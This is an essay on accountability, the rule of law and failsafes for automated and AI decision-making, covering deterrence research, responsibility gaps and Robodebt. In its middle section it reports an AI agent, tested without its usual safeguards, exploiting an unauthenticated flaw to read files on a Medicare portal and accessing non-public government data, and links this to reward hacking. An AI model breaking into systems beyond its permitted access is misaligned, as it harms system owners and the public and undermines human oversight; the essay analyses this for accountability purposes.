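# Accountability, the rule of law and failsafes for AI decision-making

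## How people who are free to break rules are kept within bounds

Accountability, the rule of law and failsafes are ways to limit the harm a decision-maker can do. Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The rule of law is the ideal that the powerful act under public, general and stable rules, which independent courts can enforce against them. A failsafe is a design feature that puts a system into its least harmful state when something goes wrong. The first two ideas developed around officials, employees and professionals, and the third comes from engineering. They matter for artificial intelligence because computer systems now make, or help make, decisions that people used to make. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) gives examples from driving, medical diagnosis, banking, the courts and military targeting.

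An automated decision is a decision about a person or matter that a computer system makes or largely determines, such as a program's refusal of a loan. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, such as using software tools, without step-by-step human direction. *Agentic AI* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2025) uses a trip to Vietnam to show how an agent differs from an ordinary chatbot. The chatbot answers a question about flight times, while the agent would book the flights and hotels, negotiate with tour operators and rearrange the plan when a flight is late. The traveller is the agent's principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Human agents also have principals. A bank is the principal of its clerks, and banks were worried about dishonest clerks long before they used computers.

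### Physical limits and norms

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) distinguishes physical constraints, which no agent can violate, from norms, which permit, require or prohibit some of the actions open to an agent. A concrete barrier across a road is a physical constraint, while a red light is a norm that a driver can break. An agent that breaks a norm may face a sanction, so Sifakis describes the choice as a trade-off between the gain from the violation and the penalty.

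Designers can sometimes turn a norm into something close to a physical limit. A bank may have a written rule against paying out more than £10,000 without permission, or it may install software that rejects such payments. The software is harder to get around, but it works only where someone can state the forbidden act precisely in advance. No software check can enforce "act in the customer's interest". Barriers also stop people who have a good reason to pass. Most of us would want a driver to be able to edge through a red light to let an ambulance by, for example. For both reasons, much of human conduct rests on norms.

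A person under a norm is free in the modest, practical sense that she could act otherwise, including by breaking the rule. Her behaviour can still be predictable. List points out that his friends can predict he will order a non-alcoholic drink in a restaurant because they know his preferences, and that the choice is still his. Likewise, a clerk who has never stolen anything in thirty years could have stolen on any working day.

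### Whether machines have free will, and why the safeguards can wait for the answer

Some philosophers now ask whether machines are free in a fuller sense. In *Artificial intelligence and free will*, Martela (2025) attributes "functional free will" to agents that combine a large language model (a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) with memory, planning and a means of acting. *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, an announcement by his employer, Aalto University, describes his two test cases: Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional killer drone. Martela argues that anyone who wants to understand and predict these agents has to assume they have free will.

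List's test for free will has three conditions. The system must be an intentional agent, which acts toward goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative courses of action. And those states must make the difference to which action it takes. List argues that a computer program could meet the second condition even if the state of its circuits fixes everything it does next, because what is possible depends on the level of description. Many different circuit states correspond to the same state of the agent, and if we describe only the agent's goals and information, more than one action can remain open. He would say the same of human beings, whose cells are also mindless mechanisms. But he does not attribute free will to thermostats or chess computers, because a mechanical explanation of them works just as well, and he does not try to show that any current AI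 system passes the test.

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) takes the opposite view. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and a sampling procedure picks one, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. Keshet regards this as randomness without authorship, because nothing in the process endorses or commits to an output. He argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can take its actions as its own and whose thoughts mean something to the agent itself. He compares a language model's outputs to a thermometer's reading, which is about the temperature only for the people who read it.

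Keshet argues partly from the claim that language models have little contact with anything beyond text. This claim fits a chatbot better than an agent like Voyager, which acts and receives feedback, though only inside a game. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "free will" should mean. List wants a notion that helps explain behaviour, and Keshet wants one that can support blame. List himself holds that moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought as well as free will.

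A bank can cap the sums a program pays out without settling whether the program has free will. It only has to know that the program might make a payment it should not, which both sides of the dispute accept. Keshet, who denies that language models choose anything, still wants designers, deployers, users and institutions to bear responsibility for them, and he treats regulation as a way to constrain and guide what the systems do. The dispute does matter for blame. Martela suggests that moral responsibility may move from the developer to the AI agent itself, which would benefit developers. Whether a system behaves differently when threatened with a penalty is a separate question, and experimenters can test it without a theory of free will.

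### Before, during and after the act

Suppose a clerk in a bank's payments department sends money on customers' instructions. She could send some of it to her own account. The obstacles to doing so fall into three periods.

Before the clerk makes any payment, the bank checks her references, trains her and gives her written rules. It also restricts her login, so that she can enter payments only up to a certain sum and cannot change a customer's address. Sifakis describes similar arrangements for agents in general. A licence or certificate signals that someone has evaluated the agent against a standard, and authority defines what it may do, as when a broker may execute transactions only within preset limits. Such measures work whatever the clerk's motives are, but someone has to foresee the abuse. For example, a clerk with a limit of £10,000 per payment can get around it by making five payments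 of £9,000.

While a bank employee works, a supervisor can see her screen, and a colleague has to approve each large payment before the money leaves. The bank may also have one person register a new payee and another pay it, so that a thief needs an accomplice. These measures take staff time on every honest payment, and they fail if the colleague approves without reading or is part of the scheme.

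Afterwards, someone who does not report to the clerk compares the ledgers with the customers' instructions. If money is missing, the bank compensates the customer, dismisses the clerk and calls the police, and a regulator may bar her from the industry. Compensation repairs the harm, and removal stops the clerk from doing it again. Punishment comes too late to prevent this payment, but the prospect of it may have influenced the clerk beforehand, and it may influence her colleagues.

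The mix of safeguards varies with the work. A surgeon can't get a second signature before each cut, so hospitals rely more on long training and licensing beforehand and on reviewing the results afterward. The later safeguards exist partly because the earlier ones miss some problems.

### Certainty and severity of punishment

Criminologists have studied how much the threat of punishment restrains people, but mainly for ordinary crime. They distinguish deterrence, in which the threat of punishment discourages an act, from incapacitation, in which prison keeps an offender away from opportunities to commit crimes. Nagin reviews the research in *Deterrence* and concludes that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) repeats the finding for policymakers, but it draws on an earlier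 essay by Nagin and so adds no independent support.

Good evidence on the effect of severity is hard to get because crime rates also affect sentencing, so a simple comparison between American states cannot separate cause from effect. Nagin therefore relies on five studies with better designs. In one, Helland and Tabarrok examined California's "three strikes" law, which imposed sentences of 25 years or more on people convicted of a third serious offence. They compared people who had two such convictions with people who had one and had been tried for a second but convicted of a lesser offence. The groups were alike in age, race and time already served. Arrest rates were about 20% lower in the group that faced the long sentence. This is a real effect, but Helland and Tabarrok estimated that the cost of the imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.

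Other increases in severity had less effect. Raphael and Ludwig found no apparent effect from Project Exile, which exposed people with a felony record in Richmond, Virginia, to much longer federal sentences for gun crimes. Lee and McCrary searched Florida crime histories for a sudden fall in offending at 18, when the harsher adult courts take over, but the change they found was tiny and far from statistically significant. A higher perceived chance of jail also had little apparent effect in Hjalmarsson's survey of young men. When they legally became adults, they raised their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points, but she found no convincing evidence that they offended less.

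The fifth study, by Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski, was a randomised trial of ways to make people pay fines they owed. The imminent threat of even a short spell in jail worked well. Nagin interprets the five results together as evidence of diminishing returns. In his view, a penalty has to be unpleasant to deter people, but adding years to an already long sentence deters them little more.

The evidence on certainty comes mostly from policing. In Minneapolis, Sherman and Weisburd roughly doubled the intensity of police patrols in a random selection of small, high-crime areas. Calls to the police about crime fell by 6% to 13% compared with the high-crime areas that weren't selected. Seven of nine evaluations of similar schemes found significant reductions, with little sign that crime had moved to nearby areas. In Washington, Klick and Tabarrok used terrorism alerts to study the effect of police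 on crime, because the alerts changed the number of police around the Mall for reasons unrelated to ordinary crime. Police presence rose by perhaps 50% during high alerts (the figure is anecdotal), and crime fell.

Nagin attributes most of this to what he calls the sentinel role, in which an officer's presence stops an offence from happening. He found little evidence that faster responses or better investigations raise the risk of capture by much. In the clerk's case, the colleague who has to approve the payment may deter more than the investigator who arrives a month later.

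Certainty is itself a product of several probabilities:

$$P(\text{sanction}) = P(\text{caught}) \times P(\text{prosecuted} \mid \text{caught}) \times P(\text{convicted} \mid \text{prosecuted}) \times P(\text{sanctioned} \mid \text{convicted})$$

If each of the four stages succeeded half the time, one offence in sixteen would lead to a sanction. Nagin stresses that the evidence is almost entirely about the first stage, arrest. It therefore offers little basis for judging laws that make prison mandatory after conviction. The chance of arrest may matter so much because arrest alone has consequences, such as the censure of family and friends and the loss of a job, whatever a court decides later.

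Most of this research concerns street crime and may not apply fully to offices. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected. Visible patrols presumably do little to deter a dishonest bank clerk. Audits and requiring a second person's approval are more likely to do so.

### Legitimacy

People respond to the risk they perceive, which can be far from the true risk. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, reviews studies that ask people how likely they think punishment is and relate their answers to their conduct. In these studies, certainty of punishment deters most, followed by speed and then severity, which broadly agrees with Nagin. The studies also suggest that deterrence is weak. In MacCoun's study of drug laws, differences in perceived risk accounted for about 5% of the variance in drug use. Perceived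 risk is therefore a poor predictor of who uses drugs, but this does not mean that repealing the laws would have only a small effect.

Tyler also reports work by Paternoster, which suggests that a risk of detection below roughly 30% has little or no influence on whether people break rules. Most occasional spot checks create a risk well below that. Ross, whom Tyler also cites, found that publicity for a crackdown on drunken driving reduced the offence only until drivers noticed that the true risk of being caught was still low.

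Tyler concludes that legitimacy, the belief that an authority is entitled to make rules and decisions, influences compliance with the law more than deterrence does. He says later research on courts, police and everyday law has widely replicated this result. People who believe an authority is legitimate feel a duty to comply even when nobody is watching, so authorities can spend less on enforcement. According to Tyler, this belief depends mainly on whether the authority uses fair procedures: it lets people state their case, applies rules consistently, explains its decisions, treats people with respect and seems to care about their needs.

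Tyler's summary calls for some caution because he largely founded the field. Much of the evidence relates people's opinions of an authority to their behaviour, and people who habitually obey may also be inclined to think well of the police. A study by Weisburd and colleagues provides stronger support for part of the theory. Officers trained in fair treatment saturated high-crime areas, and crime fell while the legitimacy of the police rose. This is evidence against the fear that enforcement always erodes goodwill. That fear has some basis, since Gneezy and Rustichini argued in "A Fine is a Price" that a sanction can weaken people's moral reasons for behaving well.

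Tyler and Blader's study of employees is the most relevant to the clerk. Rewards and sanctions both affected whether the employees followed rules, while rewards were the main influence on the quality of their work. A bank that pays fairly and listens to complaints probably gets some of its employees' honesty that way, in addition to what its auditors secure. I doubt anyone could say how much for a particular bank.

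### What changes when a machine decides

If an AI agent with the same login replaces the clerk, the measures that constrain the decision from outside still work fairly well, since a payment limit rejects an excessive payment whoever enters it. The other measures depend on facts about people, and an AI agent differs from a person in four relevant ways.

The most obvious difference between a clerk and a program is speed. A clerk who makes a bad payment in the morning may have made a handful more by the time someone checks the ledger in the evening, while a program can make thousands in that time. A review held at the same hour therefore comes after more harm has been done. Having a colleague approve each payment also works less well, because the colleague either slows the program to human pace or stops reading the payments.

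Two hundred copies of one program may share a flaw and exhibit it on the same day, whereas two hundred clerks have different characters, so finding one thief among them is little evidence about the rest. A shared flaw also weakens any scheme in which one copy approves the work of another. Removing one copy achieves little if the others stay in place. Tyler makes a comparable point about the drug trade, where a new dealer soon replaces one who is imprisoned.

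An AI agent has no savings or liberty to lose. According to Nagin, much of the deterrent effect of an arrest may come through family, friends and career, which the agent also lacks. Sifakis lists bearing the consequences of one's actions among the conditions that humans meet and current AI systems do not. A program might still respond to the mention of a penalty because it learned from text by people who do, but this would have to be tested. Sanctions that work in the familiar way have to fall on people and organisations: the developer that builds the system, the deployer that puts it to work, and the user who gives it a task. The research on deterrence applies to them directly, including its conclusion that a severe penalty accomplishes little when the chance of detection is small.

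The last difference is that a developer can correct an AI agent more directly than an employer can correct a person, which is partly an advantage. An employer can train a clerk, reward her and appeal to her conscience, but cannot directly change what she is disposed to do. A developer can retrain an AI agent, rewrite its instructions or take away its tools, and can send the correction to every copy. Tyler hopes that authorities who treat people fairly will earn their willingness to follow rules when nobody is watching. A developer may be able to build that willingness into an AI agent, but would need some way of checking that the change had worked. A developer with bad intentions has the same power. A clerk whose manager tells her to falsify a record can refuse and report him, but if an AI agent refuses, the person in control of it may be able to alter it until it complies.

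## Accountability as a duty to answer for decisions

When money goes missing at a bank, the manager asks the clerk to explain herself before deciding whether to discipline her. This exchange contains the elements of accountability that Bovens describes in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007): an actor (the clerk) with an obligation to explain herself, a forum (the manager) that can question and judge her, and possible consequences. Either the actor or the forum can be an organisation. Bovens was writing about the European Union, so his examples are mostly ministers who answer to parliament and officials who answer to courts and auditors.

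The consequences can be informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras or losing one's political career. Another body can also impose them. For example, an ombudsman who exposes waste usually leaves it to parliament to put pressure on the minister. But Bovens insists that some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information.

Accountability is easily confused with moral responsibility, liability, transparency and control. Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame or praise, and a person can deserve blame even if nobody questions her. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty for it. Transparency makes information available, but no particular body has to read a published record or ask about it. Control is broader than accountability, according to Bovens, because it includes orders,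 incentives and rules that direct conduct in advance. For example, the payment limit on the clerk's login controls her without requiring her to explain anything.

### An intrusion into a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a web portal that provides statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was evaluating an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of documents, mostly emails and text messages, that the government released in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found that the Medicare portal's server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting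 page without requiring a password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

The intrusion took place between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian eastern time. OpenAI began looking for such incidents after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a US technology firm, in July. Its security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The company waited about four more weeks before telling Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September it emailed an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Advisers to the responsible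 minister, Katy Gallagher, heard on 17 September, and the prime minister's office on 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the intrusion public in late September at a press conference in New York.

On 6 October a parliamentary committee on AI, with 12 members from both houses, questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, at a hearing in Sydney. OpenAI was the actor and the committee was the forum. The obligation was the weakest of Bovens's elements. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). More importantly, Australia was still considering a law to make companies report such incidents. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not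 sent its email. The company therefore had a large say in whether and when anyone could call it to account.

Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. When asked why it had not gone straight to ministers, he replied that staff had seen a technical problem and looked for technical counterparts, an answer that KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes at length. These answers concern people's choices, and a committee can press a witness on them. It could not usefully question the agent, so members depended on OpenAI's reading of its own records to learn what the agent had done. Services Australia was checking that reading against its server logs.

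That account had already changed once. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that when the government announced the breach, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the agent's dealings with three other government websites as apparently "entirely normal". By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five government sites, some of it not public.

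The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, passed judgement by calling the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable". A parliamentary committee cannot convict or fine a company for breaking into a computer, so it could only generate bad publicity and recommend new laws. Others could go further, and the government was still reviewing whether the intrusion had broken Australian law. These possible consequences are enough to meet Bovens's definition, though they look mild. OpenAI said it would welcome mandatory reporting, so that requirement is hard to regard as a punishment. Kwon also said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that it had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. If so, the company has changed its behaviour, although the evidence for this is its own testimony.

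The Australian government also had to give an account. Gallagher released the emails after a request from a senator, Fatima Payman. They include a text message in which the security chief of Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. A forum that relied on either side to volunteer information might have waited longer for it.

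### The responsibility gap

The committee could criticise OpenAI for its delay without deciding whether anyone was to blame for what the agent did. Some philosophers argue that for machines of this kind the answer may be no one. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gave the problem its name, and Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Their reasoning, put together, goes as follows:

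1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if that person could foresee it and had enough control over it.
2. The maker and the operator of a machine that learns cannot, even in principle, predict everything it will do.
3. So neither of them is fairly responsible when it does harm in a way they could not predict.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either.
5. So no one is responsible for the harm.

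The first premise fits how we treat ordinary machines. If a car works as its manual describes, the driver answers for where it goes. If the brakes fail, the driver has lost control through no fault of her own, so we excuse her and turn to the manufacturer. Matthias argues that learning can excuse the manufacturer too, because the machine's behaviour then depends on experience that no one programmed into it. He concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face the responsibility gap.

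Sparrow supplies the fourth premise. He imagines an autonomous weapon that commits what would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose the wrong targets, and the commanding officer did not choose this target. Sparrow thinks punishing the weapon makes no sense because it cannot suffer. He concludes that armies should not use the weapon if no one can answer for the deaths, an option Matthias dismisses.

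The second premise is true of particular acts, because nobody at OpenAI could have predicted the server, the flaw and the hour. It is much less plausible for kinds of act. Hilbert bases his proposal in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) on that difference. He argues that people make deliberate choices at five layers of every machine-learning system, starting with the objective function, the formula that scores the system's performance during training. In the Medicare case, one company made the choices at all five layers.

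| Hilbert's layer | What people choose | In the Medicare case |
|---|---|---|
| Objective function | What the system is to optimise | OpenAI set the goals of training |
| Training and alignment | The data and the feedback that shape the system's behaviour | OpenAI trained the model |
| Deployment | The setting, the audience and the safeguards | OpenAI ran it on the internet without the usual safeguards |
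| User interaction | The particular request | OpenAI asked for research on medical spending |
| Duty of care | Whether to watch for harm and correct it | OpenAI found the breach by 12 August and reported it on 10 September |

Hilbert then asks three questions about each layer: whether the choice belonged to this party, whether it caused a foreseeable harm, and what share of the responsibility the party bears. The more specific the party's intention, the more culpable it is. For example, someone who tells an agent to break into a server is more culpable than someone who designed the agent carelessly.

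Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. To adapt his example, the maker of an ordinary die cannot say when a customer will throw five sixes in a row, but can work out that the chance is 1 in 7,776 for any five throws. If five sixes would set off an explosion, the maker could hardly use the die's unpredictability as an excuse. With enough customers, an unlikely event becomes close to certain. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of its weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, which Hilbert calculates as 630,000 people, assuming 900 million users. The company therefore cannot treat an encounter with such a user as a surprise, although the figure does not show that ChatGPT made any of them ill.

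The objection to Matthias is that foreseeing a kind of failure is enough to make someone responsible for it. We already hold dog owners responsible for bites, even though they cannot predict which visitor their dog will bite. But whether a failure was foreseeable depends on how broadly we describe its kind. It was foreseeable that the agent would cause some sort of trouble, but not that it would break into the Medicare portal through its reporting page. If a description as vague as "some sort of trouble" counts, every harm is foreseeable and the test no longer distinguishes a careful developer from a careless one.

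The right description of the Medicare case seems to lie between these extremes. An agent under pressure to find an answer may go around a barrier to get it. Hilbert lists reward hacking, in which a system scores well by a route its designers did not intend, among the known behaviours that emerge from training. OpenAI could not have learned from the Hugging Face attack, which came weeks later, and Kwon called the situation novel. But a developer can see that an agent without its usual safeguards needs watching, even without knowing which barrier it will get around. On this reasoning, OpenAI is responsible for running the agent with too little supervision, even if no one there is responsible for the intrusion in the way a burglar would be.

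Hilbert's stronger claim, that an unbroken chain of human intention runs through every output, is less convincing. He quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that people intend the means they take to their chosen ends. But in the Medicare case the agent chose the means, and the person who set the task may have known nothing about them. OpenAI is connected to the break-in because it ran a risk, and one can run a risk without intending the result. Hilbert could drop the language of intention here and keep most of his proposal. He says the chain would break only if a system could replace its own objectives with goals that did not derive from any human input, and he maintains that no existing system can. He also discloses that he has testified as an expert in litigation over social media algorithms and AI, so he has an interest in the subject.

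Others reach a similar conclusion without his theory of layers. In a white paper summarised in Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*, Gervais and Nay point out that courts routinely attribute intentions to corporations, which have no minds. They conclude that a machine's autonomy should not by itself create a gap. Matthias himself now seems more worried about power than about prediction. In 2023 he told The Irish Times that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and the rich, who can afford to ignore rules.

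Accountability is harder in practice when the layers belong to different companies. Hilbert concedes that it is hard to divide responsibility among the data suppliers, developer, deployer and user, and harder still to prove what went wrong inside an opaque model. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* reports an example from Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, in which an agent distributes its work across thousands of subagents and no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. Bovens uses the term "the problem of many hands" for the human version, in which so many officials work on a policy that outsiders cannot tell who did what. His simplest remedy is to hold the organisation to account as a single actor, without first identifying the guilty employee.

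Some gap probably remains, because a developer could take every reasonable precaution and its system could still do harm of a kind nobody had imagined. Then perhaps no one deserves blame, as with many accidents that involve no computer. The developer could still have a duty to explain what happened and what precautions it had taken. Accountability in Bovens's sense does not require the forum to know in advance that the actor is guilty, since the forum asks questions partly to find out.

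### Blaming the wrong person, or no one

Tracing a harm to a person does not prove that the person should take the blame. In the self-published preprint *The decision no one authored*, Walton observes that someone may have full power to intervene in a system's decision without ever having judged the aims and standards behind it. If we blame that person because the record leads to them, Walton would call it scapegoating.

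Madeleine Clare Elish described an especially common form of this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system she had little control over fails, which protects the system and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control of the aircraft. The pilots made serious errors, but Elish argues that public accounts concentrated on those errors and neglected the automation, which had left the pilots with little practice at taking over when it disconnected.

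A bank could create a crumple zone by asking a clerk to approve thousands of an AI agent's payments a day. She could stop any payment but would have no time to examine them, and her name would be on every mistake. In the Medicare case, almost twelve weeks had passed since the intrusion by the time someone checked the tip-off inbox, a day and a half late, but it would still be easy to blame that person.

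Dan Davies describes the opposite failure in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024): the accountability sink, an arrangement such as a rule book or a computer system that separates a decision from anyone who could be made to answer for it. Suppose a bank's program refuses a customer a loan. The employee at the branch cannot change the result, her manager refers the customer to head office, head office blames the software, and the software's supplier says the bank chose the settings. Each of them may be telling the truth. The customer has no one to argue with, and the bank misses a chance to correct the rule because her complaint never reaches anyone who could change it.

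New York City's MyCity chatbot could easily have become such a sink. It told business owners that they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips, an answer nobody at City Hall had written. Air Canada went further after its customer service chatbot misinformed a passenger about fares, arguing unsuccessfully that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". Since January 2026 California has barred defendants in civil cases from pleading that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, according to Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability. The rule removes one way to avoid answering for a decision, but it doesn't help a customer who cannot find out which company to sue.

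A firm can let a program make its decisions and tell customers that the program has the last word, while also having an employee approve the results in case a court asks who was in charge.

### Whether a computer can be accountable

A line from a 1979 IBM training manual has become popular again: "A computer can never be held accountable". The manual concluded that computers should therefore not make management decisions.

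In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, Masley thinks this is nearly the opposite of the truth. He accepts that we cannot punish a computer socially, but he considers such punishment a clumsy way to improve behaviour or prevent harm, and thinks we have better ways with computers. A company can record everything a self-driving car does, take it off the road and rewrite its software. Doing the same to a human driver would involve constant surveillance and brain surgery. Many people who run over animals also drive away before anyone can read the number plate. Masley roughly estimates that human drivers kill 75 to 150 times as many animals as Waymo's driverless cars over the same distance.

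His claim about correction is well supported, since a developer can change every copy of a faulty system. But someone has to notice the fault first, and the Medicare case shows how long that can take even when the records exist. OpenAI's agent left traces that the company's security team documented almost two months later. The company has since reported spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. Reviewing surveillance records can be expensive even though computer surveillance is cheap to set up. Someone also has to decide what counts as a fault, and a company that answers to no one may correct only the faults that cost it money.

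Masley expects Waymo to behave well because even slight bad publicity would do the company a lot of harm. In his own example, then, deterrence works on the company rather than the car, which has nothing to lose.

Redress also has to come from people or organisations. The owner of a dead cat may want compensation, an apology or an honest account of what happened, and new software for the car provides none of these. Masley says little about redress, perhaps because he is mainly interested in how many cats die in future. That is a reasonable priority, but it neglects owners whose cats have already died.

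The sharpest disagreement is over blame. Masley treats it as a tool, to be dropped when a better one is available. Sparrow argues that respect for the dead and their families requires someone to be able to answer for a killing in war, and that repairing the weapon would not be enough even if it never misfired again. Evidence about safety cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what blame is for.

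In Bovens's terms, Masley describes a very effective kind of control. An AI agent can produce an explanation of its conduct on request, which may be useful evidence if someone checks it against the logs. But it cannot decide to withhold a notification for four weeks or to run an evaluation without the usual safeguards. Masley would not object to questioning the people who made those decisions, since he agrees that nobody should use computers to avoid accountability.

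## The rule of law as a test of automated decisions

A forum that questions a decision-maker needs a standard for judging the answers. For governments, one such standard is the rule of law, which requires people in authority to act within established public norms rather than follow their own preferences (*The Rule of Law*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016).

The opposite of the rule of law is arbitrary power, which its holder exercises at will and the people under it cannot challenge. Nouws and Dobbe (2024), in *The Rule of Law for Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration*, look for arbitrary power in government software. The people who design and use a program can exercise power at will. For example, a designer may choose a cut-off because it is easy to code, and an official may rely on the program only when he agrees with its output. Nouws and Dobbe also count power as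 arbitrary when citizens cannot contest, predict or understand it, or when it produces unfair decisions because it ignores the circumstances of the case.

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, gave the best-known account of the form that legal rules should take in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He set out eight requirements:

1. General: the rules cover kinds of people and cases, not named individuals.
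2. Public: the people subject to the rules can find out what they are.
3. Prospective: the rules exist before the conduct they govern.
4. Clear: people can understand the rules, if necessary with a lawyer's help.
5. Consistent: the rules do not contradict one another.
6. Possible to obey: the rules do not demand what people cannot do.
7. Stable: the rules change slowly enough for people to plan around them.
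8. Applied as announced: officials follow the published rules.

Fuller thought that a government which meets these requirements treats its citizens as people who can understand rules and run their own lives. Joseph Raz defended a thinner version, in which a legal system can satisfy the rule of law and still be unjust. He compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which makes the knife work better whether it is used for good or bad. The British judge Tom Bingham objected that a state which savagely persecutes part of its people does not observe the rule of law, even if it scrupulously follows its own statutes. Raz's version has a practical advantage for testing software, because people who disagree about how generous welfare should be can still agree that a program breaks the law.

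Waldron argues in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* that Fuller's list leaves out what most people want when they demand the rule of law. Lawyers for Guantanamo Bay detainees, for example, wanted hearings at which their clients could answer the evidence. Waldron therefore adds a second list, which includes an impartial tribunal, the right to present evidence and argument, a reasoned decision and some right of appeal. Raz's list also included fair hearings and accessible courts. More fundamentally, Waldron argues that applying a rule to a person differs from deciding what to do about a dilapidated house, because the person has her own view of how the rule applies to her.

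### Two programs for the same benefit

Suppose a city is choosing between two programs to decide housing benefit claims. Programmers wrote the first by hand from the regulations, and one of its lines rejects anyone with savings above £16,000. The second is a learned model whose criteria nobody wrote down. Its developers gave it 100,000 old claims with the officials' decisions, and a training procedure adjusted thousands of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs mostly matched those decisions.

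Fuller's list can apply to a program as well as to the regulations, even though neither program is a law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, laws both impose requirements on citizens and instruct officials how to respond. If the city's staff accept the program's output without consulting the regulations, its criteria become the rules that determine who gets the money, and it makes sense to judge them by the whole list.

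| Requirement | Hand-written program | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| General | Meets it if the code names no individuals | Meets it in form, though a rare combination of facts may pick out one family |
| Public | Meets it if the city publishes the rules in the code | Breaks it, because published weights do not reveal the criteria |
| Prospective | Meets it if the city sets the rules before they apply | Doubtful, because claimants may discover a criterion only through a refusal |
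| Clear | Meets it if a plain-language version accompanies the code | Breaks it unless someone can extract an accurate explanation |
| Consistent | Testers can find contradictory rules and remove them | Doubtful, because a trivial difference between claims may reverse the result |
| Possible to obey | Meets it if the regulations do | Doubtful, because claimants cannot deliberately satisfy unknown criteria |
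| Stable | Meets it until someone edits the code | Meets it if the city freezes the model, but retraining can change the criteria unnoticed |
| Applied as announced | Meets it only if the code matches the regulations | Testers can look for departures from the regulations but cannot rule them out |

The hand-written program does better, but its advantage depends on people meeting certain conditions, and the last is especially hard to meet. If the regulations allow a "reasonable" rent, a programmer has to replace the word with a number, and the program enforces a limit that no legislature passed. Nouws and Dobbe warn that designers can give a system a logic that does not match the law, either because the law is vague or because they want to simplify a complicated situation.

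The officials who decided the 100,000 old claims may not have known their own criteria either, as a defender of the learned model could fairly point out. But the regulations bound those officials, and a claimant could show that a particular refusal departed from the regulations. A model that imitates the refusals reproduces any unlawful patterns in them, and it contains no sentence that a claimant could identify as the mistake.

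### Robodebt

Robodebt, the popular name for an Australian debt-collection scheme, used hand-written rules of the simplest sort. From July 2015 to November 2019 the government used it to look for overpaid social security benefits. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and the amount they received for a fortnight depended on what they had earned in it. The scheme compared those reports with tax records, from which it took a person's income for the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out how the comparison worked. The system spread the year's income evenly over its fortnights:

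$$\text{assumed income per fortnight} = \frac{\text{employment income for the year}}{26}$$

If the assumed income was higher than the person's reported income, the system inferred that she had under-reported and prompted her to prove otherwise. If she did not, the government demanded the money back.

Suppose a student has no job from July to December, truthfully reports no income and receives benefits for 13 fortnights. In January she stops claiming and starts work, and by the end of June she has earned $13,000. Averaging her earnings over the year gives an income of $500 for every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. If every dollar earned reduces the benefit by 50 cents (a simplified rate), the system calculates a debt of 13 × $250 = $3,250, although she owes nothing. The same formula gives the right answer for someone who earned $500 every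 fortnight.

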